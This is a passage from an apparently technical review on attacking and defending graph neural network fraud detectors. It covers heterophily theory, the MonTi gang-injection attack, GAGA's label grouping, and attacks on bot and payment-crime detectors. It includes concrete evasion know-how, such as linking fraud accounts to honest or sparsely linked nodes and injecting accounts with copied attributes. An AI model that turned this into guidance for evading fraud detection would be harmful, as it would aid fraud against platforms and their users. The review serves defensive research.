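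*BRACE* (2026), a paper on ensembles of table-based models, updates the few-label comparison. Its figures for older detectors match GADBench's where they overlap, so it adds evidence mainly about newer ones. SpaceGNN, a recent GNN, reaches an AUPRC of 59 to 71 on T-Social, depending on the test setting, compared with 8.4 for GCN in GADBench. But it trails tabular foundation models by at least 16 points. These networks train in advance on many tables and then predict from a few labelled rows, and here they receive the graph flattened into columns. Several fraud detectors, including CARE-GNN and H2-FDetector, ran out of memory or time on T-Social. GNN designers have also moved toward table-based models. DPF-GFD, the 2026 detector with two filtering paths, uses a tree ensemble as its last step to score each account.

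*FinFraudBench* (2026) provides new financial graphs with several types of node, but it scores models on small balanced test sets, in which half the cases are fraud. These scores understate the share of alerts that would be false when fraud is rare. On the credit card data, the detector GAAP caught 44% of the frauds, and its F1 implies that about 98% of its alerts were correct. At a fraud rate of 1%, only about one alert in three would be correct.

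### What a fixed graph leaves out

None of these tests varies heterophily alone. Yelp and T-Social differ in how mixed their neighbourhoods are, but also in size, density, features and the source of their labels, so GCN's different scores on them cannot be attributed to any one of these factors. Liu, Zheng and colleagues come closer by comparing accounts within T-Finance, and they found the same pattern on Weibo, a social media graph. But the accounts with few anomalous neighbours may share other traits, such as more ordinary features or fewer links. A cleaner experiment would keep the features and labels of one fraud graph, rewire its edges in steps, and run the same models at each step.

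The graphs are also fixed before any detector runs on them, so the fraudsters never learn which accounts were caught and cannot adapt. The closest thing to such a response is the change on Elliptic after the dark market shut down, but that was a reaction to the closure, not to a detector. XGB-Graph's neighbour averages describe the neighbours that past fraudsters had, and its benchmark scores don't show how it would rank a fraudster who chose new neighbours to change those averages.

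## Theory of attacks: which added connections mislead a detector

Scores on a fixed graph do not show how a detector will react when a fraudster adds links to look less suspicious. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) show in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* that, for a simple GNN that relies on homophily, the most harmful single change to the links is to connect the target to a node of another class. For a fraudster, that means linking to an honest user, which is relation camouflage. But the theorems assume that every class is equally homophilous, which is not true of fraud graphs, and the experiments include no fraud graph.

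### One changed link in a simplified network

Zhu and colleagues analysed a much simpler network than a real detector. They assumed the following:

- Each node's features are a blurred copy of its label. There is one number per class, and the number for the true class is the highest.
- A share $h$ of every node's neighbours belongs to its own class, and the rest divide evenly among the other classes.
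- The GNN averages each node with its neighbours twice and then applies one set of weights, with no nonlinear step.
- All nodes near the target have the same number of neighbours, $d$.

With such regular features, the best weights have an exact formula, and the trained GNN labels every training node correctly. The attacker adds or removes one link after training, which makes this an evasion attack. The attack's gain is how much it lowers the target's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin starts at 1, and the GNN mislabels the target once the margin falls below 0.

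For two classes, linking the target to a node of the other class that has $d_a$ neighbours gives a gain of

$$\frac{(d+1)\,\big[\,d_a\,(d(2h-1)+2h) + d + 2\,\big]}{(d_a+1)^2\,\big(d(2h-1)+1\big)^2}$$

Linking a node to one of its own class changes the margin by the same amount as linking it to one of a different class, but in the opposite direction. Removing a link reverses the sign of the change.

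### Homophilous graphs

On a homophilous graph, an attacker gains only from changes that increase heterophily, so it has to link the target to a node of another class or remove a link to a node of the target's own class. The theorem applies when homophily $h$ is at least 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.5 for two classes. If every node has ten neighbours and homophily is 0.9, adding one link to the other class lowers the margin from 1 to 0.88. At a homophily of 0.6, it lowers the margin to 0.56, because averaging has already brought the classes closer together.

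Zhu and colleagues also proved that a link to the target itself does more harm than a change two steps away. With ten neighbours and a homophily of 0.8, their formulas give the direct link only 14% more harm. They seem to understate the gap, because a message from two steps away is averaged twice but the formula dilutes it only once. If it is diluted twice, the direct link does about eight times as much harm. This helps fraudsters, who control their own links and few others.

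### Heterophilous graphs

On a heterophilous graph, the best attack depends on how many neighbours the target and the new neighbour have. If either has few, the attacker still gains by increasing heterophily. If both have many and homophily is low enough, the attacker gains by reducing heterophily, for instance by linking the target to a node of its own class.

When there are two classes and both nodes have ten neighbours, the gain from a link to the other class simplifies to $(20h-8)/(20h-9)^2$, which changes sign at $h = 0.4$.

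| Homophily | Gain from a link to the other class | Gain from a link to the target's own class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

The formula is undefined at 0.45. At that value, averaging makes the two classes identical, as in the worked example where a fraudster and an honest account got the same score, so there is no working classifier to attack.

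The sign changes because a new neighbour influences the target in two ways. In the first round of averaging, the target takes in the neighbour's own features, and in the second it takes in the neighbour's average. Suppose homophily is 0.3 and the new neighbour belongs to the target's class. Its features support the correct label, but seven of its ten neighbours belong to the other class, so its average supports the wrong one. The second influence is three times as strong, so this same-class link misleads the GNN.

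If the new neighbour has only one link, its average can never point to the wrong class, so linking to a node of the target's own class never helps the attacker. With two links the threshold is 0.18, and with a hundred it is 0.45, if the target still has ten. (The formula makes the weight of the new link depend on the neighbour's number of links, whereas in a plain average it would depend on the target's. This affects the size of the gain but not its sign.)

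### Why the threshold of 0.4 does not apply to fraud graphs

The theorem assumes that both classes have the same homophily, so its threshold cannot be applied to the homophily of fraud nodes alone, which is 0.07 on Amazon and 0.18 on Yelp. Those low values therefore do not imply that a fraudster should link to other fraudsters. On Yelp, about 18% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are fraudulent, while roughly 87% of a legitimate review's neighbours are legitimate. The theorem's conditions cannot hold when fraud is rare, because every mixed link has one end in each class. If all nodes have equally many links and the same share of mixed ones, the two classes must be the same size.

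We can use the worked example from the theory section in place of the missing theorem. One account in ten is fraudulent, and on a single score honest accounts average 0 and fraudsters average 2. If on average half of a fraudster's nine neighbours are fraudulent, averaging each account's score with its neighbours' scores gives fraudsters a mean of 1.1 and honest accounts a mean of 0.1. Adding nine honest neighbours to a fraudster lowers its mean to 0.58, just below the midpoint of 0.6, so a cut-off at the midpoint would miss it.

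When each account has 99 neighbours and no fraudsters are linked to each other, the order is reversed, with fraudsters averaging 0.02 and honest accounts 0.22. Adding another honest neighbour then makes a fraudster look slightly more suspicious, whereas adding six links to other fraudsters raises its average to 0.13, on the honest side of the 0.12 midpoint. The result for heterophilous graphs therefore carries over to fraud graphs, but only if fraudsters avoid one another much more than chance predicts.

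The direction of the effect reverses at the level of homophily where the two classes have the same average, which on a dense graph is just below the overall share of fraud. Yelp's fraud-node homophily of 0.184 is above that level, so links to honest nodes should help a fraudster there. Fraudsters on the merged Amazon graph are so close to it that adding links of either kind would hardly change how an averaging detector ranks them. But such a detector hardly recognises them even without added links, so the graphs on which a GNN performs worst are not necessarily those on which adding links is the best way to fool it.

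### Honest neighbours are easy to find

A model that relies on homophily treats honest neighbours as evidence that a node is honest. Fraudsters who post ordinary reviews for cover may know nothing about GNNs, but they make the change that the theorem for homophilous graphs identifies as harmful.

Class imbalance makes it easy for a fraudster to connect to honest accounts. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training labels and plans on a surrogate model, but a fraudster can find honest neighbours without either. If 1% of accounts are fraudulent, ten accounts picked at random are all honest about 90% of the time. If the two classes were the same size, that would happen about once in a thousand tries. Adding fraudulent neighbours is much harder for a lone fraudster, who must know which accounts are fraudulent or open new ones.

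In theory, a fraudster also gains more from honest neighbours with few links, since their own features are less diluted. On a review site, reviewing a popular product adds hundreds of honest neighbours at once, but they tend to have many links themselves. Reviewing an obscure product adds few neighbours. The theorems cover one added link at a time, so they do not show which choice is better.

### More weight for a node's own features

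Adding links does not change a node's own features, so a GNN that gives those features more weight should be harder to mislead. Zhu and colleagues proved this for homophilous graphs by comparing an ordinary averaging layer with one that gives a fixed weight $\alpha$ to the node itself and $1-\alpha$ to its neighbours' mean.

Suppose a node in a two-class graph has ten neighbours, eight of them in its own class. Plain averaging gives the node's own features a weight of 1/11, and one added link to the other class lowers the margin by 0.14. After seven such links the margin is zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the first link lowers it by only 0.06, and the margin never reaches zero, however many links are added, because the neighbours' mean never fully cancels the node's own features.

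The result can reverse on heterophilous graphs, where a node's neighbours point to the other class. Giving slightly more weight to the node's own features may then bring the signals from the node and its neighbours closer to cancelling, which makes the GNN easier to mislead. The proof also relies on the features being truthful. A fraudster can rewrite its own reviews, which will affect a detector more if it gives more weight to a node's own features.

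### Experiments on citation, social and patent graphs

Zhu and colleagues tested their theory on three homophilous citation graphs (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and two others, FB100 and a sample of Snap Patents. FB100 is a Facebook network with two classes and an edge homophily of 0.53, which is close to chance. The Snap Patents sample has five classes and an edge homophily of 0.13. They generated the attacks with Nettack, which uses a GCN as a surrogate and picks the links that most reduce a target's margin.

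When Nettack could change only one link, it almost always added one. On the citation graphs, every successful change increased heterophily. On FB100, half of the successful attacks joined two nodes of the same class, but the GCN had mislabelled the new neighbour in every such case. A neighbour's predicted label therefore matters more than its true label. This suggests that linking to an accomplice the detector has missed could help a fraudster as much as linking to an honest stranger. Nearly all the new neighbours on FB100 and Snap had only one or two links, as the theory predicts.

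In a larger test, Nettack could change as many links before training as the target node already had. The table gives the percentage of target nodes labelled correctly on the clean graph and after the attack. GraphSAGE, GPR-GNN and APPNP keep a node's own features separate in some way.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | FB100 | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 / 18.3 | 72.8 / 20.6 | 56.1 / 0.0 | 30.6 / 2.2 |
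| GraphSAGE | 82.2 / 36.7 | 70.6 / 31.7 | 60.0 / 33.9 | 24.4 / 16.7 |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2 / 21.7 | 67.8 / 24.4 | 56.7 / 2.8 | 27.8 / 4.4 |
| APPNP | 72.2 / 58.3 | 68.3 / 56.1 | 58.9 / 36.7 | 28.3 / 25.0 |
| Features only | 64.4 | 70.6 | 57.8 | 30.0 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 40% means 40 percentage points, which is APPNP's lead over GCN on Cora (58.3 against 18.3). Separating ego features did not always help much, as GPR-GNN's scores show. On all four graphs and on Pubmed, a network that ignores the links did better under attack than every model in the table. The attack on Pubmed also worked after training, when a fraudster would face a finished detector. GCN fell from 85.0 to 5.6 and GraphSAGE from 84.4 to 34.4, while APPNP fell only from 86.7 to 81.7.

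These scores probably overstate the robustness of models that separate ego features, because every attack was generated by Nettack against a GCN. An attacker who targeted GraphSAGE might have found more damaging links. Some of the highest scores came from combining ego separation with a defence that simplifies the graph before training. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports that attacks designed against that defence break the version built on a GCN.

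Robustness certificates do not depend on the strength of a tested attack. Zhu and colleagues made many randomly altered copies of each graph, took the model's most common prediction across them, and calculated how many link changes were guaranteed not to change it. APPNP's total score for certified robustness was 11.1 times GCN's on Snap, the largest improvement in the paper, but both models were only about 27% accurate there. On FB100 the ratio was 1.7, and on Cora APPNP's score was 6.3 times that of the best model without separate ego features. Even APPNP's guarantee covered fewer than two added links on average on all four graphs, while a single review on the Amazon graph can add hundreds.

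None of this shows that the result holds for fraud graphs. The five graphs have no rare fraud class, and the tests measure only accuracy. The nodes are papers, patents and Facebook users, and nobody was trying to avoid detection.

### Nodes that differ from the rest of the graph

*On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (Loveland, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the fraud case because it analyses a node whose homophily differs from that of the training nodes. In its two-class model, a GNN that adds a node's features to its neighbours' raises or lowers the margin in proportion to that difference. If the training graph is homophilous and every node has ten neighbours, the GNN classifies a node correctly only if more than 45% of its neighbours share its class, so it would classify a fraudster with two fraudulent neighbours as honest.

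In this model, the training classes still have equal homophily, so it does not describe a detector trained on fraudsters whose neighbours are mostly honest. It better fits a fraudster who changes their links after training. On Cora and a co-authorship graph, GNNs did worse than a features-only network on the nodes whose neighbourhoods were least like the rest.

Loveland and colleagues write that separating a node's own features from its neighbours' usually reduces the effect of an unusual neighbourhood. Their experiments on synthetic graphs support this, but their formulas support it only in part. With ten neighbours and a homophily of 0.9, the effect is slightly larger with separation (1.23 compared with 1.11), because the trained weights rely mostly on the neighbours' total, which is the stronger signal in that graph. Separation therefore protects a detector only if training gives the node's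 own features enough weight.

Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025), in *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, proved that the attack also works in reverse. With a fixed classifier, making a homophilous test graph more homophilous, or a heterophilous one less so, reduces errors. On Elliptic, a graph of Bitcoin transactions, favouring links that a separate model classified as homophilous raised a fixed GCN's score from 52.4 to 64.3. An appendix covers unequal class sizes, but it only moves the decision boundary and keeps the mix of neighbours the same for both classes, so the rare-fraud case remains open there too.

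### Dissimilar neighbourhoods and weak guarantees

Heterophilous graphs need another way of recognising harmful links, since honest links there also join unlike nodes. Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* that attackers join nodes whose neighbourhoods differ, whether or not the nodes themselves are alike. On Chameleon, a standard heterophilous graph, comparing the features of two linked nodes did not separate malicious links from ordinary ones, but comparing the average features of their neighbours did. On Squirrel, a similar graph, the attacks raised homophily.

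Their theorem relates the attacker's objective to the similarity of neighbourhoods during training, but they argue only informally from there to which links an attacker would choose. That conclusion also conflicts with the two-class result above, in which the most harmful new neighbour on a strongly heterophilous graph belongs to the target's class and so has a similar neighbourhood. However, Zhu, Ai and colleagues study poisoning, while the two-class result concerns an already trained model. On a fraud graph close to random wiring, honest and fraudulent accounts have similar neighbourhoods anyway, so neighbourhood similarity would not reveal a camouflage link.

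*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also concludes that new neighbours with few links do the most damage, by treating each added link as noise in the target's average.

Guarantees are harder to obtain when homophily is low. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) tested certificates against poisoned labels and links on synthetic graphs and found them useful only when edge homophily was about 60% or higher. Yelp's edge homophily is about 77%, but that figure mostly reflects links between legitimate reviews, so it does not show that such a certificate would protect the detection of fraudulent reviews.

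### Attacks on features

All the theorems so far leave the features untouched. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) studied attacks that change the features and leave the links fixed. For a simplified GCN, they proved that the attack that shifts the model's output most has two independent parts. The graph determines how much each node's features change, in proportion to the square root of the node's number of links (counting one to itself), and the model's weights determine which features to change.

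The optimal attack does not apply directly to fraudsters, who can change only their own accounts and want to shift their own scores, not the whole output. Mafi and colleagues offer a version for attackers who control some of the nodes, though they do not claim it is optimal. It makes the largest changes to the best-connected accounts the attacker controls.

On two citation graphs, feature changes planned on a GCN were 97% to 104% as effective against GraphSAGE, APPNP and two other designs as against the GCN itself. GraphSAGE and APPNP, among other models, held up better than GCN when Nettack changed links. Keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours' may help against a fraudster who adds honest neighbours, but it gave almost no protection against feature changes in the citation-graph tests.

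## Simulated attacks on fraud detectors

In simulations, a gang that adds enough new accounts can fool fraud detectors (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025, *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*). After the attack, CARE-GNN, which discards dissimilar neighbours, missed 88% of the targeted fake news articles, and PC-GNN, which balances its training batches, missed 94% of the targeted fake reviews. Both detectors were already missing many of these frauds before the attack, and the same attack achieved little on an insurance graph. The experiments do not show whether heterophily or class imbalance made the detectors vulnerable.

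### The three gangs

The attack, called MonTi, is a graph injection attack that tries to hide a whole group of fraud nodes at once. Choi and colleagues ran it in three settings:

- In YelpChi, the nodes are reviews. A gang is a set of fake reviews by the same user, or of the same product in the same month.
- In GossipCop-S, the nodes are news articles, and an edge joins two articles that several of the same Twitter users shared. Only the strongest 5% of these links remain, plus those needed to hold the graph together. A gang is a set of fake articles that the same user tweeted.
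- In LifeIns, the nodes are claims from an anonymous medical insurer, whose experts defined the edges and helped to group the fraudulent claims. The insurer did not allow further details.

| | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
| Share fraudulent | 23.6% | 14.5% | 1.0% |
| Average neighbours per node | 469 | 168 | 15 |
| Gangs | 2,438 | 1,435 | 380 |
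| Average frauds per gang (test set) | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average new nodes per gang | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average new links per gang | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

These gangs are groups in the data, and nobody confirmed that their members worked together. A Twitter user who shared two fake stories may have believed both.

### What a gang knows and may add

The simulated gang knows the whole graph, every node's features and some of the labels. It cannot see the detector, so it trains a surrogate model and uses it to plan the attack. The new nodes appear only after the detector has been trained, and every new link connects to at least one new node.

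Two caps limit the attack. The number of new nodes $\Delta$ and the number of new links $\eta$ are

$$\Delta = \max\big(\lfloor \rho \min(B, \bar B) + 0.5 \rfloor,\ 1\big), \qquad \eta = \Delta \cdot \max\big(\lfloor \min(d_T,\ \xi \bar d) + 0.5 \rfloor,\ 1\big)$$

$B$ is the total number of the gang's frauds and their direct neighbours, and $\bar B$ is its average over all gangs. $d_T$ is the average number of links per fraud in the gang, and $\bar d$ is the average per node in the whole graph. Choi and colleagues set $\rho$ to 5% on GossipCop-S and YelpChi and 20% on LifeIns. They set $\xi$ to 10% on GossipCop-S and 50% on YelpChi and LifeIns.

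On YelpChi, for instance, an attacker hiding a gang of five fake reviews with 500 neighbours may add 25 reviews, each with up to 84 links. The added reviews equal only 5% of the neighbourhood, but the attacker has to post five for every one they want to hide.

Attackers can also choose links more freely in the simulation than on a real site. A Yelp reviewer picks the business, date and star rating, but the defender's rules then determine the links. MonTi can link a new node to any 84 nodes from the gang, its surroundings and the other new nodes.

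### What the attack exploits

A gang can add new nodes to the graph, and each new node's features enter the averages of every node it is linked to. The best features and the best links for a new node therefore depend on each other. Most earlier injection attacks chose either the features or the links first, and added nodes one at a time. MonTi generates the features and links of all new nodes together, and evaluates them by how far they lower the gang's fraud scores relative to its benign scores on the surrogate. It can also give some new nodes more links than others.

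The worked example shows why the features matter so much. It took nine new neighbours with the ordinary honest score of 0 to bring a fraudster's average from 1.1 to just below the cut-off of 0.6. A single new neighbour with a score of −10 would bring it down to 0.09. MonTi keeps each feature within the range found in the graph, but this still allows extreme values, as well as combinations of features that no real review has.

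The gang's new accounts are themselves fraudulent, so linking them to its other nodes *raises* fraud-node homophily if we count true labels. Zhu and colleagues' attacks on a Facebook graph likewise showed that a neighbour's predicted label matters more than its true one. MonTi therefore needs the detector to classify the new accounts as honest, but it does not need to make a fraudster's neighbourhood more heterophilous.

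### Misclassification before and after

In the most realistic test, the gang planned its attack on a plain GCN, then used it against a different detector. The table gives misclassification rates in per cent. The last column gives the net share of previously caught frauds that the detector missed after the attack.

| Graph | Detector | Before | After | Caught frauds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.02 | 88.40 | 78% |
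| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.62 | 89.36 | 76% |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.68 | 41.34 | 25% |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.79 | 55.59 | 37% |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.13 | 94.21 | 86% |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.00 | 29.63 | 2% |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.42 | 18.63 | 3% |
| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.17 | 19.78 | 4% |
| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.68 | 27.25 | 14% |

MonTi did better than four older injection attacks in nearly every case. G-NIA, usually the best of them, raised CARE-GNN's rate on GossipCop-S only to 60.67.

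Choi and colleagues also let the gang plan on the same type of detector as the one it attacked, trained from different random starting weights. This should help the attacker, and it raised GAGA's misclassification rate to 46.94% on GossipCop-S, 37.66% on YelpChi and 35.03% on LifeIns. On YelpChi, however, it weakened the attacks on the other two detectors. CARE-GNN missed only 31.92% when the gang planned on CARE-GNN, and PC-GNN missed 69.93% when the gang planned on PC-GNN, both far below the rates in the table. More damaging plans existed, since the gang found them by planning on a GCN. The search probably failed to find them because both detectors either keep or drop each neighbour outright, which gives little guidance to an attacker that works by small adjustments. A low misclassification rate can therefore result from a weak attack, which may also partly explain the low rates on LifeIns.

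Choi and colleagues conclude that fraud detectors are more robust than general-purpose GNNs because they can handle heterophily. The difference is large on LifeIns. When the gang planned its attack on the same type of model, GCN's misclassification rate rose from 27.72% to 99.47% and GAT's from 16.75% to 100%. But on GossipCop-S, the fraud detectors CARE-GNN and PC-GNN missed 90%, hardly better than the 93% to 97% of the general-purpose networks. No experiment tested whether handling heterophily protected the fraud detectors on LifeIns.

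### Frauds missed without an attack

CARE-GNN and PC-GNN were poor detectors on GossipCop-S even before the attack. Their AUROC was 86 and 78, compared with 93 for GCN and 95 for GAT, and they missed about half of the targeted articles. They also mislabelled 19% and 25% of the test articles outside the targeted gang, compared with 9% for GAGA. The rates of 88% and 89% therefore overstate what a gang would gain against a sensible choice of detector for this graph. The result for GAGA, which had the best AUROC at 96, is more informative.

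The rates are averages over gangs, weighted by size. In GossipCop-S, an article that several users tweeted belongs to several gangs and counts once for each. The 2,438 gangs have more than 20,000 members in total, counting repeats, but only 3,898 distinct fake articles, so widely shared articles dominate the figures. In YelpChi, a fake review counts about once.

A node counts as misclassified when its benign score exceeds its fraud score, equivalent to a cut-off of 0.5. Choi and colleagues report AUROC only for the graphs before the attack, so we can't tell how far the hidden frauds fell in the ranking. Some may have fallen just below the cut-off, where a platform that checks a fixed number of top suspects would still find them.

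Attacks can also do harm that the misclassification rate doesn't measure. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an attack on general-purpose GNNs that shifts a model's confidence without changing its answer. Its motivating example is a fraudulent node whose score drops from 99% to 60%. The detector still labels the node fraudulent, so the attack would have a success rate of zero by MonTi's measure. But a platform that automatically blocks only high-scoring accounts would have to send this one to a human reviewer.

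### Large gangs and large budgets

The attack worked better on gangs with larger surroundings. Choi and colleagues split the GossipCop-S test gangs into three groups by $B$. The second column follows from their formula for the cap, and the other columns give misclassification rates before and after the attack, with GCN as the surrogate.

| Frauds plus neighbours | New nodes allowed | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
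|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 1 | 48.04 → 58.69 | 54.46 → 61.63 | 16.39 → 27.95 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | 51.30 → 83.39 | 58.35 → 86.44 | 11.59 → 27.97 |
| Over 1,000 | 50 or more | 55.00 → 98.70 | 61.41 → 98.22 | 28.66 → 56.14 |

They take this as a warning about large fraud gangs, but $B$ mostly counts neighbours, so a single fake article with 2,000 neighbours would fall in the top group. The cap also grows with $B$, so the largest gangs had at least 50 times as many new nodes as the smallest, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of resources. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues varied the caps and found that the rates rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

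The top row may matter more for security than the bottom one because it shows an attack that a lone fraudster could carry out. Adding a single article with at most about ten links raised the share of missed frauds by 7 to 12 percentage points for all three detectors.

### Random attributes and random links

MonTi's planning matters less than its reputation for sophistication suggests. Choi and colleagues switched off parts of the attack on GossipCop-S, again with GCN as the surrogate.

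| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.02 | 55.62 | 21.68 |
| Random attributes, planned links | 78.18 | 77.81 | 25.70 |
| Planned attributes, random links | 79.64 | 81.40 | 39.33 |
| Same number of links for every new node | 87.28 | 88.66 | 42.17 |
| Full attack | 88.78 | 89.90 | 43.70 |

When either the attributes or the links were chosen at random, CARE-GNN still missed 78% to 80% of the targeted frauds, so about three quarters of the attack's effect remained. Distributing the links unevenly, one of MonTi's main innovations, added only 1 or 2 percentage points.

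The random attributes are copied from existing articles, three quarters of which are genuine. This version is easier to carry out than the full attack, because every new node has the features of an existing article. It also shows that the attack does not depend on outliers like the account with a score of −10. The random links are still restricted to joining the new nodes to the gang, its surroundings and each other.

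The obvious missing experiment would use random attributes and random links together. If CARE-GNN still missed about 70%, a gang could defeat it by publishing ordinary articles close to the gang's own fake ones, with no surrogate model and no knowledge of the graph. If the rate fell back to about 50%, the gang would need to plan the attributes, the links or both.

The results for GAGA were different. With random links, the attack lost only a fifth of its effect, but with random attributes it lost four fifths. GAGA's design helps to explain this.

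### How GAGA sorts neighbours

Wang and colleagues, who built the graph of Baidu websites, designed GAGA to make more use of known labels. For each relation, it sorts a node's neighbours into known benign, known fraudulent and unlabelled groups. It averages the features within each group and does the same for neighbours two steps away. The node itself always goes into the unlabelled group so that its own label cannot leak into the input.

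On Yelp, with three relations and two steps, this gives six averages per relation. Adding the node's own features once per relation brings the total to 21 lists of numbers. GAGA marks each list with its relation, distance and group. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns how much weight to give each list.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of GAGA's grouping by replacing it with a single plain average and keeping the transformer. On Yelp, AUROC fell from 94.4 to 90.8 and AUPRC from 80.1 to 69.8. On the Baidu graph, GAGA had an AUPRC of 92.5, compared with 69.7 for GraphSAGE.

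The grouping also limits the influence of new accounts. Suppose a fake review has nine neighbours, three known to be benign, one known to be fraudulent and five unlabelled. If a gang adds nine new neighbours, they make up nearly half of a plain average over the neighbourhood. In GAGA they all join the unlabelled group, where they outnumber the six nodes already there (including the review itself), but the averages of the two labelled groups stay the same. Choi and colleagues explain GAGA's robustness the same way, and this explanation also fits the ablation, in which GAGA was hard to mislead with copied attributes. The new nodes can still affect the labelled groups indirectly, because a new node that links to a known honest node brings that honest node within two steps of the gang.

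This protection depends on having labels. Wang and colleagues point out that if few of a node's neighbours are labelled, most fall into the unlabelled group and GAGA works like an ordinary GNN. LifeIns comes close to that case. Only 10% of its nodes have labels in training and the average claim has 15 neighbours, so about 1.5 of them are labelled, compared with about 67 on YelpChi and 188 on GossipCop-S. GAGA was the hardest of the three detectors to fool on YelpChi and GossipCop-S and the easiest on LifeIns. We would expect this from GAGA's design, though the graphs differ in other ways too, and the gang could add relatively more nodes on LifeIns.

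### Injected nodes that do not stand out

Choi and colleagues limited how many nodes a gang could add but did not check whether anyone would notice them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. They define a node's homophily as the similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. They use features instead of labels because an attacker does not know all the labels.

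For a simplified GNN, injecting nodes can provably do at least as much damage as adding edges between existing ones, because the attacker chooses the new nodes' features. But as the attacker tunes those features to do more harm, the new node becomes less similar to its target, like an account with a score of −10 among accounts that score between −2 and 4. A defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes then deletes most of the attacker's edges.

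Their solution is to reward the attack for keeping the new nodes similar to their neighbours. They tested it against 38 defence models on six graphs. On a Reddit graph, the best of the similarity-based defences had an accuracy of 94.1% on the targeted nodes. An ordinary injection attack lowered this to 92.4%, and the homophily-preserving version lowered it to 56.4%, below the 70.7% scored by a network that ignored the graph. Another kind of robust model still reached 86.1% under the homophily-preserving attack. Against GNNs without any defence, the homophily-preserving version did less damage than the ordinary one.

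The six graphs and 38 models include no fraud graphs or fraud detectors. However, the same kind of attack should also get past CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which keep the neighbours whose predicted scores are closest to the node's own, because these filters do a similar job to Chen and colleagues' defence. It is also easier for an attacker to go unnoticed on a fraud graph, because honest users there are already linked to unlike nodes.

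Injected nodes may not stand out at all if they are real accounts. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports a node injection attack in which the added nodes were other real users with their features unchanged. By Chen and colleagues' measure, homophily hardly changed, and no attacked graph scored below the lowest-scoring training graph. A gang that buys or rents established accounts would be in a similar position.

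### Bots, insurance claims and payments

A gang also has to keep its new accounts from being caught. MonTi's objective covers only the frauds the gang wants to hide, and Choi and colleagues do not report how many of the added nodes the detectors flagged. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors of Twitter bots by adding one new account with one link for each bot they wanted to hide, and required both accounts to pass as human. They planned the attack on a surrogate model, kept the new account's attributes within statistics collected from human users, and converted the plan back into a profile that somebody could create.

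The attack succeeded more than 73% of the time on two datasets against four GNNs commonly used for bot detection, and the detectors caught fewer than 13% of the new accounts. The attack needs only one new account per bot, whereas MonTi's YelpChi attack needs about five new reviews per fake review. However, it was tested on common GNN architectures, not on designs like CARE-GNN that are meant to counter camouflage.

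Simpler disguises seem to be much less effective. In *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a poisoning attack that changed both features and links. On a graph of 13,643 medical insurance claims, they chose some of the fraudulent claims at random and moved features that a fraudster might control, such as the sum reimbursed, into the middle of the range for normal claims. They also changed the provider on each chosen claim to that of a random normal claim, which gave it new, mostly normal neighbours under the graph's rule for linking claims. This is closer to what a fraudster could do than MonTi's free choice of links. On the Amazon review graph, where the features are anonymous, they altered random features and added links directly.

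Wu and colleagues compared CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA only on clean data. They ran their attacks on general-purpose GNNs, networks designed to withstand manipulation, and their own defence. Most scores changed little. With a quarter of the frauds disguised, GCN's AUROC on Amazon fell from 83.0 to 82.4 and GAT's from 91.6 to 88.3. If the disguised frauds had become indistinguishable from honest users and detection of the rest had not changed, GAT's score would have fallen to about 81. On the insurance graph, GCN's score went up and down as the attack rate changed, and one defence scored higher with a quarter of the frauds disguised than with none.

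The attack was weak partly because Wu and colleagues did not search for the most harmful changes. The detectors could also learn from the disguised frauds, which kept their correct labels in training. AUROC over all nodes may hide worse performance on the disguised ones, so scores for those alone would have been more useful.

Changing features alone can also help fraudsters. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) presents a tool that determines whether *any* allowed change would alter a prediction, so its results do not depend on how well an attack searches for one. For GNNs that average over neighbours on the Amazon and Yelp graphs, changing a single attribute could produce a wrong prediction in up to 75.8% of cases. This is a worst-case figure for wrong predictions in general, not a rate of missed fraud, and the GNNs were again general-purpose.

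Payment networks need a different kind of attack because two accounts can exchange many payments, each with its own amount and time. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, attacked GNNs designed for money-laundering detection on such graphs. Their attacker redirects payments to new recipients without changing the senders. It also tries to preserve the network's total numbers of two-way transfers and three-account loops, because a bank could notice a change. These attacks lowered AUPRC much more than untrained baseline changes did.

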